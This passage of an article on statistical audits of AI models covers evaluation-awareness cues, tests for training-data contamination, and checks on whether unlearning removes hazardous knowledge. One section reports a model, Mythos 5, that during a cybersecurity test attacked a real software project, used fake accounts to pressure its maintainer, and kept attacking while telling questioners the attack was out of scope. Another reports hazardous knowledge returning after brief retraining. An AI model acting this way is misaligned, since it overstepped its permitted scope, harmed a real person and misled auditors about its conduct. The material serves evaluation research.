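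Garg and colleagues cite two other studies that found smaller effects. In 2025 work by Sheshadri and colleagues, only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. A 2026 paper by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stating awareness of an evaluation has limited effect on behaviour. This finding concerns what models say, so it does not contradict an experiment that changes the prompt. The four models in the five-cue study were of moderate size and answered without a reasoning step, and larger reasoning models may react differently.

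### Telling a model that the target is real

The reverse experiment gives the model evidence that it is not in a simulation. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted. During the attack, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

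Järviniemi and colleagues (October 2026) replayed the incident with simulated tool results and no internet access. They started from the summary that had replaced the model's history just before the malicious submission, as happens periodically on long tasks. They replaced misleading words in it, such as "persona", with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They tested nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, with 25 runs at each.

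The attack rate did not fall even with all 16 clarifications. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, so its attack rate in this situation is above 88% with 95% confidence. Its answers to direct questions did change, and with about four clarifications it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. An auditor who relied on those answers would have misjudged what the model would do. Adding a section that told the model not to attack reduced attacks to 3 in 25 runs.

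The replay is strong evidence that these clarifications made little difference in this situation, but weaker evidence that Mythos 5 would behave the same in tests and in ordinary use. All the runs continued one transcript, so for a general claim they count as a single task. The clarifications may also have failed to convince the model during the task, since in some runs it still treated the maintainer as simulated in its reasoning.

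### Natural cues

Most real tests include no statement that they are tests, but a model may recognise them from details such as the fictional company and the conveniently placed password file mentioned at the start. These natural cues are much harder to audit than an inserted sentence because they are part of the task. If the auditor removes the password file, the model loses both a sign that it is in a test and the opportunity to steal the passwords, so either loss could explain a change in behaviour. The file belongs in A as a cue and in C as part of the task, and changing the notation would not separate these roles.

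An auditor who compares existing evaluation prompts with ordinary traffic would have to hold fixed everything that legitimately affects the response, such as the topic and how harmful the request is, and estimate the probability that a prompt with those features comes from an evaluation. This probability will often be close to 0 or 1, and the conditional independence test will then have little power, as it does when an application nearly reveals the applicant's gender.

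The auditor may also not know what the cues are. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often answered that he was simulated. Its reasons included an instruction file for an AI coding assistant in his project, the mention of AI tools in his profile, and the date, which was 2026. All of this was equally consistent with a real programmer in 2026, and few auditors would have thought to list any of it as a cue. The auditor also can't simply take the list from the model, because the reasons it gives may not be what caused the attack. The researchers found that its invalid reasons all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they suspect it of motivated reasoning.

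An inserted sentence is a poor stand-in for the natural cues in a typical test. Users rarely say that a request is a formal safety evaluation or insist that everyone involved is real. A model may react to the oddness of either sentence, or may take an assurance that the situation is real as a sign that it is not. An inserted cue could therefore have a larger or smaller effect than natural ones.

No published study seems to have applied the CRT or knockoffs to evaluation cues under those names. This hardly matters for inserted cues, because exact McNemar tests like those of Garg and colleagues already give the same p-values as a CRT. For natural cues, the most promising approach is to randomise as many of them as possible. For each task, an auditor could toss one coin to decide whether the company name is realistic, another to decide whether the dates are consistent, and so on. If a language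 model writes the versions, it may change other things too, as in the rewriting experiments described earlier.

Each feature's distribution given the others is then known exactly, so a CRT can test the features one at a time. Knockoffs would be just as easy to make, because a fresh coin toss is a perfect copy that is uncorrelated with the original. But the CRT is the better choice for a dozen possible cues, because the knockoff+ filter has a minimum list length. The AISI replay comes close to this design. At each level the researchers picked compatible clarifications at random, so anyone who knows the selection rule could use a CRT to test which of the 16 clarifications mattered for a model whose behaviour varied.

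To find candidate cues, the auditor could use an automated search like that of Karvonen and colleagues, which tries 5 to 15 edits per behaviour and costs about one or two dollars each time. They also gave a second language model three tools for reading the audited model's activations, including an SAE, and asked it to predict which edits would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved on the predictions it made from the transcript alone, so the auditor still has to run the edited prompts. When a search tries many edits, some will seem to work by chance, and some edits change several things at once. The auditor should therefore rewrite the promising edits so that each changes only one feature, then test them on new tasks, assigning the versions at random.

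## Tests for hazardous knowledge stored in a model's weights

An auditor can add an evaluation cue to a prompt or leave it out, but can't do the same with knowledge the model acquired in training, because that knowledge is stored in the weights. Developers usually measure hazardous knowledge with an exam such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). According to *ICCU* (2026), WMDP has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

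The expected score for a model without the hazardous knowledge is also uncertain, because some of the questions are harmless. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of the 128 cybersecurity questions they reviewed tested ordinary knowledge, such as the command for compressing files. The model originally answered 58% of the exam correctly. If it forgot everything dangerous, guessed on the other 108 questions and still answered 58% of the harmless ones correctly, it would score about 30%, compared with 25% for guessing on every question.

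### A fact needs alternatives

Suppose A is a hazardous fact and R is the model's answer. A is a constant because it has only one possible value, and every variable is independent of a constant. The null hypothesis that R is independent of A given C is therefore true even if the model recites the fact word for word. Testing this hypothesis is informative only if the auditor treats the fact as one draw from a population of alternatives, any of which could have been in the training data instead.

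*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) defines the false alarm rate of a test for whether a model was trained on a particular text. In its thought experiment, a developer collects the text and tosses a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The false alarm rate is the proportion of models trained without the text that the test would flag. Nobody can measure this rate for a large commercial model, because that would require training many such models on data that only the developer has.

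Their solution is to randomise part of the text. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article. An auditor can rank all N possible numbers by the probability the model gives them. If the model was trained without the article, the article's number is no more likely to rank high than any other, so its probability of ranking in the top k is at most k/N. This is a CRT in which A is the number, and the auditor redraws it while the trained model stays fixed.

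Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, use random strings that some texts already contain, such as the cryptographic hashes (random-looking codes that a program computes from a file) and shortened web links common in code and forum posts. They generated 127 new strings for each real one and tested whether the real ones had unusual ranks. With 100 real strings per dataset, all 31 tests on data that the models had trained on gave p-values of 0.0031 or less. The seven tests on unseen data gave p-values between 0.066 and 0.96, so there were no false alarms at the 1% level. Seven tests are too few to rule out a high false alarm rate, since a method with a 10% rate would also pass all seven about half the time. The test did raise false alarms when the new strings differed from the real ones in a detail such as capital letters,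 which is the familiar problem of a wrong conditional sampler.

The random choice must also leave no trace elsewhere in the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained without the books would still assign a higher probability to the real name, because its training data would include reviews and encyclopedia articles about them. In a copyright case, the test would then wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the books. This matters less in an audit for hazardous knowledge, because a model that learned a dangerous procedure from a summary is as worrying as one that learned it from the original paper.

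The larger obstacle is that nobody chose the facts of biology or chemistry at random from a list. If a model ranks a true statement above an invented alternative, its training data may have included the statement, or the model may have inferred that the alternative is implausible. The methods below use other sources of randomness, so each tests something narrower than whether the model stores the fact.

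### The order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the questions in a public test set to test whether the set was in a model's training data. A model that has trained on the file may have learned which question follows which, and will then give the published order an unusually high probability. In this test, A is the order, C is the set of questions, and the statistic is the log-probability that the model gives to the whole file. The auditor shuffles the questions many times and counts how many shuffled files get at least as high a log-probability as the published one. If the makers shuffled the questions before publishing them, every order was equally likely, so the resulting p-value is exact for any model.

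With 100 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below about 0.01, and every shuffle requires running the model on the whole file again. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into about 50 blocks and shuffle within each. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published version, then apply a t-test to the differences. This test can give much smaller p-values, but its false alarm rate is guaranteed only in large samples.

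To measure the test's power, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets, most with 500 to 1,000 questions. The t-test detected none of the three sets that appeared once (p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48). All seven sets that appeared at least ten times gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. In further runs with one to seven copies, the test began to detect some sets at two copies, and the detection threshold was around four.

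Oren and colleagues tested four open models on eight public benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The smallest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, and correcting for about 30 tests raises it to about 0.03. They excluded 14 of the 57 subject files in one benchmark, MMLU, because the test had flagged those files for models that could not have trained on them, a sign that the questions had never been shuffled.

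The order test can easily produce a false finding if the benchmark file is unshuffled. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) ran the test on models that answer questions about medical images. LLaVA-OneVision seemed to have trained on a pathology benchmark (p = 0.002), but BLIP-2, an older general model with no known medical training, gave p = 0.0016 on the same benchmark. This is probably because the publishers had grouped the questions by source slide, and a question can be easier to predict when it follows another about the same slide.

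Their strongest result is for OmniMedVQA, another medical collection. The test flagged all five of the medical and general models, while BLIP-2's p-value was 1.000, which Xu and colleagues interpret as clean of contamination. But if the order were random, a p-value that rounds to 1.000 would occur only about once in 2,000 tests. BLIP-2 gave the published order an unusually low probability. The order therefore probably has some structure of its own, which makes the five small p-values weaker evidence of contamination than they seem.

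*STAMP Your Content* (2025) criticises the order test for assuming that the training data contained the questions in their published order. A model trained on the same questions in a different order will usually pass. The test can show that the WMDP file leaked into training, in which case the model's exam score may overstate its knowledge. It cannot detect hazardous knowledge learned from textbooks, because learning from textbooks would not make the model favour one order of the questions.

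### When the comparison texts differ in date or style

Most tests for training data have no random order or string to rely on, so they compare the suspect texts with texts the model has not seen, often ones published after its training data were collected. Zhang and colleagues point out that newer articles mention newer events, so a model can treat the two groups differently even if it trained on neither. If an auditor compares 500 older passages with 500 newer ones, and the difference in style alone shifts the model's log-probabilities by a fifth of a standard deviation, a test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm almost nine times out of ten.

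Questions from the same benchmark can also differ too much. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied three detection methods to 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases. One method compares a suspect dataset with an unseen one, for which they used the training and test questions of the same benchmark. It wrongly flagged all three sizes of OLMo 2 as having trained on the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the two sets of questions differ in difficulty or style.

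*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) recommends running the same procedure on texts that the model cannot have memorised. If these texts also produce findings, the method is at fault. But the control texts must resemble the suspect ones, so an auditor without a good comparison set may also lack a good control.

These methods also need enough questions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, consider a test set of which the model has seen only some questions. If e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations, then a 5% test on m questions has 80% power when the share that the model has seen is at least about

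2.49 / (e × √m)

We can estimate e from a language model whose training data are fully known. Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens that included some MMLU questions exactly once (*Hubble*, 2025). The best detection score separated these questions from ones not in the training data with an AUC of 0.58, which corresponds to an e of about 0.29 if the scores are normally distributed. At that value, an audit of WMDP's 408 chemistry questions would require the model to have been trained on over 40% of them, and an audit of the 1,273 biology questions would require about a quarter. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula was unreliable for small audits, so an auditor should also simulate the planned test.

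### Associations that only training can explain

Simnacher and colleagues use the cases themselves as the population, and each case has its own A. As in their audit of parliamentary speeches, any information about A that R contains and the source text C does not must have come from training. They illustrate this with a model much simpler than a language model.

C consists of ten random numbers, and A is the first of them plus random noise. For a new case, the model finds the k training cases with the most similar C and averages their values of A to get its prediction, R. The noise is unrelated to C, so it can't be predicted from C.

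If the test cases are new, R contains nothing about their noise, and the PCM raised false alarms at about the intended 5%. If the test cases were in the training data, the nearest neighbour of each case is the case itself. Its own A then makes up 1/k of the average:

R = (own A + A of the k − 1 other neighbours) / k

With k = 2, raising a case's noise by 1 raises its prediction by 0.5. With k = 10, the prediction rises by only 0.1, which is harder to detect against the rest of the average. The correlation between R and A given C is at most 1/√k, or 0.71 for k = 2 and 0.32 for k = 10. As expected, the test rejected most often for k = 2 and less often as k grew.

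The example also shows that fixed weights do not guarantee independence, although Thams and Lundborg's argument might suggest that they do. The nearest-neighbour model's weights are fixed, but they contain the noise of any case that was in the training data. Thams and Lundborg's dataset avoids the problem because the model wrote the comments after training and so could not have memorised them.

To test for hazardous knowledge, the auditor would need many cases with different values of A. A harmless version could use a list of solvents, where C describes each solvent, A is its boiling point and R is the model's estimate of A. But a molecule's structure determines its boiling point at a given pressure, so if C includes the full structure, the null hypothesis is true of every model. If C includes only what a good student would use, a rejection could mean that the model has memorized the boiling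 points or that it is better at chemistry than the student. The test works best for arbitrary details, such as catalogue numbers, but these rarely make knowledge dangerous.

### Facts assigned by a coin

A developer can create the missing population before training. They write 100 pairs of harmless invented facts, such as a fictional village holding its fair in May or in September. For each pair, they flip a coin to choose which version to include in the training data. After training, the auditor checks which version the model gives a higher probability. If the facts left no trace, the model prefers the included version of each pair with probability one half. If it prefers the included version in 60 of the 100 pairs, the one-sided p-value is about 0.028.

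This is a CRT in which each redraw tosses the 100 coins again. A model may favor May over September as the month for a fair, but the coin was equally likely to select either, so such preferences cannot cause false alarms. They reduce power, because a model with a strong preference will choose the same version whichever one it was trained on. The developer can remove some of this noise by subtracting the preference of a similar model trained without either version. Power is modest in any case. If training raises the chance of a match to 60%, a test at the 5% level on 100 pairs will miss the effect almost four times out of ten.

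Wei and colleagues ran a similar test with pairs of real sentences that had the same meaning. They inserted one of each pair at random into the training data and recorded which one the model preferred. They also inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions, and chose at random how many copies of each to include, from 0 to 256. How many copies a model needed to memorise a text depended on the size of the training data, and larger models needed fewer. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model did not remember them.

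Assigning the version at random also solves a problem that *FictionalQA* (2025) found with invented events. Models trained on articles about these events became better at answering questions about them, but some results suggested that they had learned what such articles are generally like rather than the individual facts. The two versions in a pair share a style, so only the fact can explain a preference for the included version.

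An auditor's findings depend on how they ask. Wei and colleagues inserted chats between users with invented personalities into training data. When given a username, the model was close to chance at picking the right personality from ten. When given the personality instead, an 8-billion-parameter model picked the right username 34% of the time for chats that appeared 64 times in training, compared with 10% for guessing. An auditor who asked only the first question would have concluded that the model had retained almost nothing from the chats.

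Coin-assigned facts show how sensitive a method is, but they don't show whether the model has learned a real hazardous fact, because a coin flip didn't determine whether that fact was in the training data. They could still help check a safeguard. Suppose a developer filters out documents about dangerous biology before training. The developer could put the invented facts in harmless documents that the filter should remove, then test whether the trained model prefers the versions in those documents. A clear preference would show that some of the documents got through the filter.

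### Audits of unlearning

Unlearning is further training, or another change to a model, that is meant to remove specific knowledge. Developers usually report that accuracy on WMDP has fallen to near 25%, the level expected from guessing, while general ability has barely changed. However, accuracy can fall this far while all of the knowledge remains in the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) changes a model's activations as it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. This reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%. With 1,987 questions, a one-sided test of whether 26.47% is better than guessing gives a p-value of about 0.065. An auditor testing at the 5% level would therefore have found no significant evidence of the knowledge, even though the weights were the same as before.

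Further training can also bring the knowledge back. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a standard unlearning method left the same type of model with 26% accuracy on the biology questions. Three passes of training on related material raised this to 51%, and in another experiment, training on 60 samples raised it to 63%. A version designed to resist such training reached only 36% after 60 samples. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods in a similar way, and none prevented relearning once the attackers tried enough learning rates.

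Further training may teach a model the knowledge again, so a recovery alone does not prove that the knowledge was still there. Sixty samples seem too few to teach the answers to hundreds of questions, but they might restore the model's willingness to answer. To test whether the knowledge was kept or retaught, the auditor can divide the facts at random into two halves, train on one and test on the other. If accuracy also recovers on unrelated facts that the new material did not contain, the model must have kept them, or enough to work them out. Giving the same training to a model that never had the knowledge would show how much of the recovery is due to reasoning or exam technique.

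Statistical tests of unlearning differ in their null hypotheses. *K-Bench* (2026) tests the null hypothesis that unlearning changed nothing. It uses McNemar's test to compare each answer before and after unlearning, and corrects for multiple testing separately on knowledge to be forgotten and knowledge to be kept. The plan, fixed in advance, has 600 pairs per test and over 95% power to detect a 30% relative reduction. The 600 pairs come from three runs of 200 queries, so if the runs share the same queries, they amount to fewer than 600 independent pairs for claims about queries in general. A rejection favors the developer, but a 30% reduction would still leave 70% of the original level.

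A stricter null hypothesis compares the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the data. Under a common definition, unlearning succeeds if, for any set of possible models S,

P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in S) + δ

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) interprets this guarantee in terms of an auditor's false alarms and missed detections. If S is the set of models that the auditor would flag, and the auditor flags 5% of retrained models, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 they can flag at most 5.5% of unlearned ones. The guarantee has to come from a proof about the unlearning procedure, since an auditor with one model and a non-significant result cannot establish it.

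A rejection is also hard to interpret. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) points out that an unlearned model can differ from the retrained one for reasons unrelated to the forgotten data, such as a different training procedure. It suggests testing whether the unlearned model could have come from any procedure that never used the data. This criterion is closer to what people mean by successful unlearning, but it is much harder to test because the auditor would have to consider every such procedure.

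Estimating how much knowledge remains is more useful than a yes-or-no answer. *SMI* (2026) argues that audits of unlearning make unavoidable errors when they classify individual items as seen or unseen. It instead estimates the share of supposedly forgotten items that still resemble training data, with a range for that share. To support a claim of removal, the top of the range would have to be low, and the auditor would need to repeat the estimate after serious attempts to recover the knowledge.

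Wei and colleagues could measure removal directly because they had also trained models without the inserted texts. They applied three unlearning methods to half of the texts that their largest model had seen 256 times, aiming to match the model that had never seen them. No method managed this without damage elsewhere, and all three made the model worse on the other half of the texts, which it was supposed to keep. To make the same comparison for hazardous biology, a developer would have to train a second model on data filtered to remove it, and the comparison would depend on how well the filter worked.
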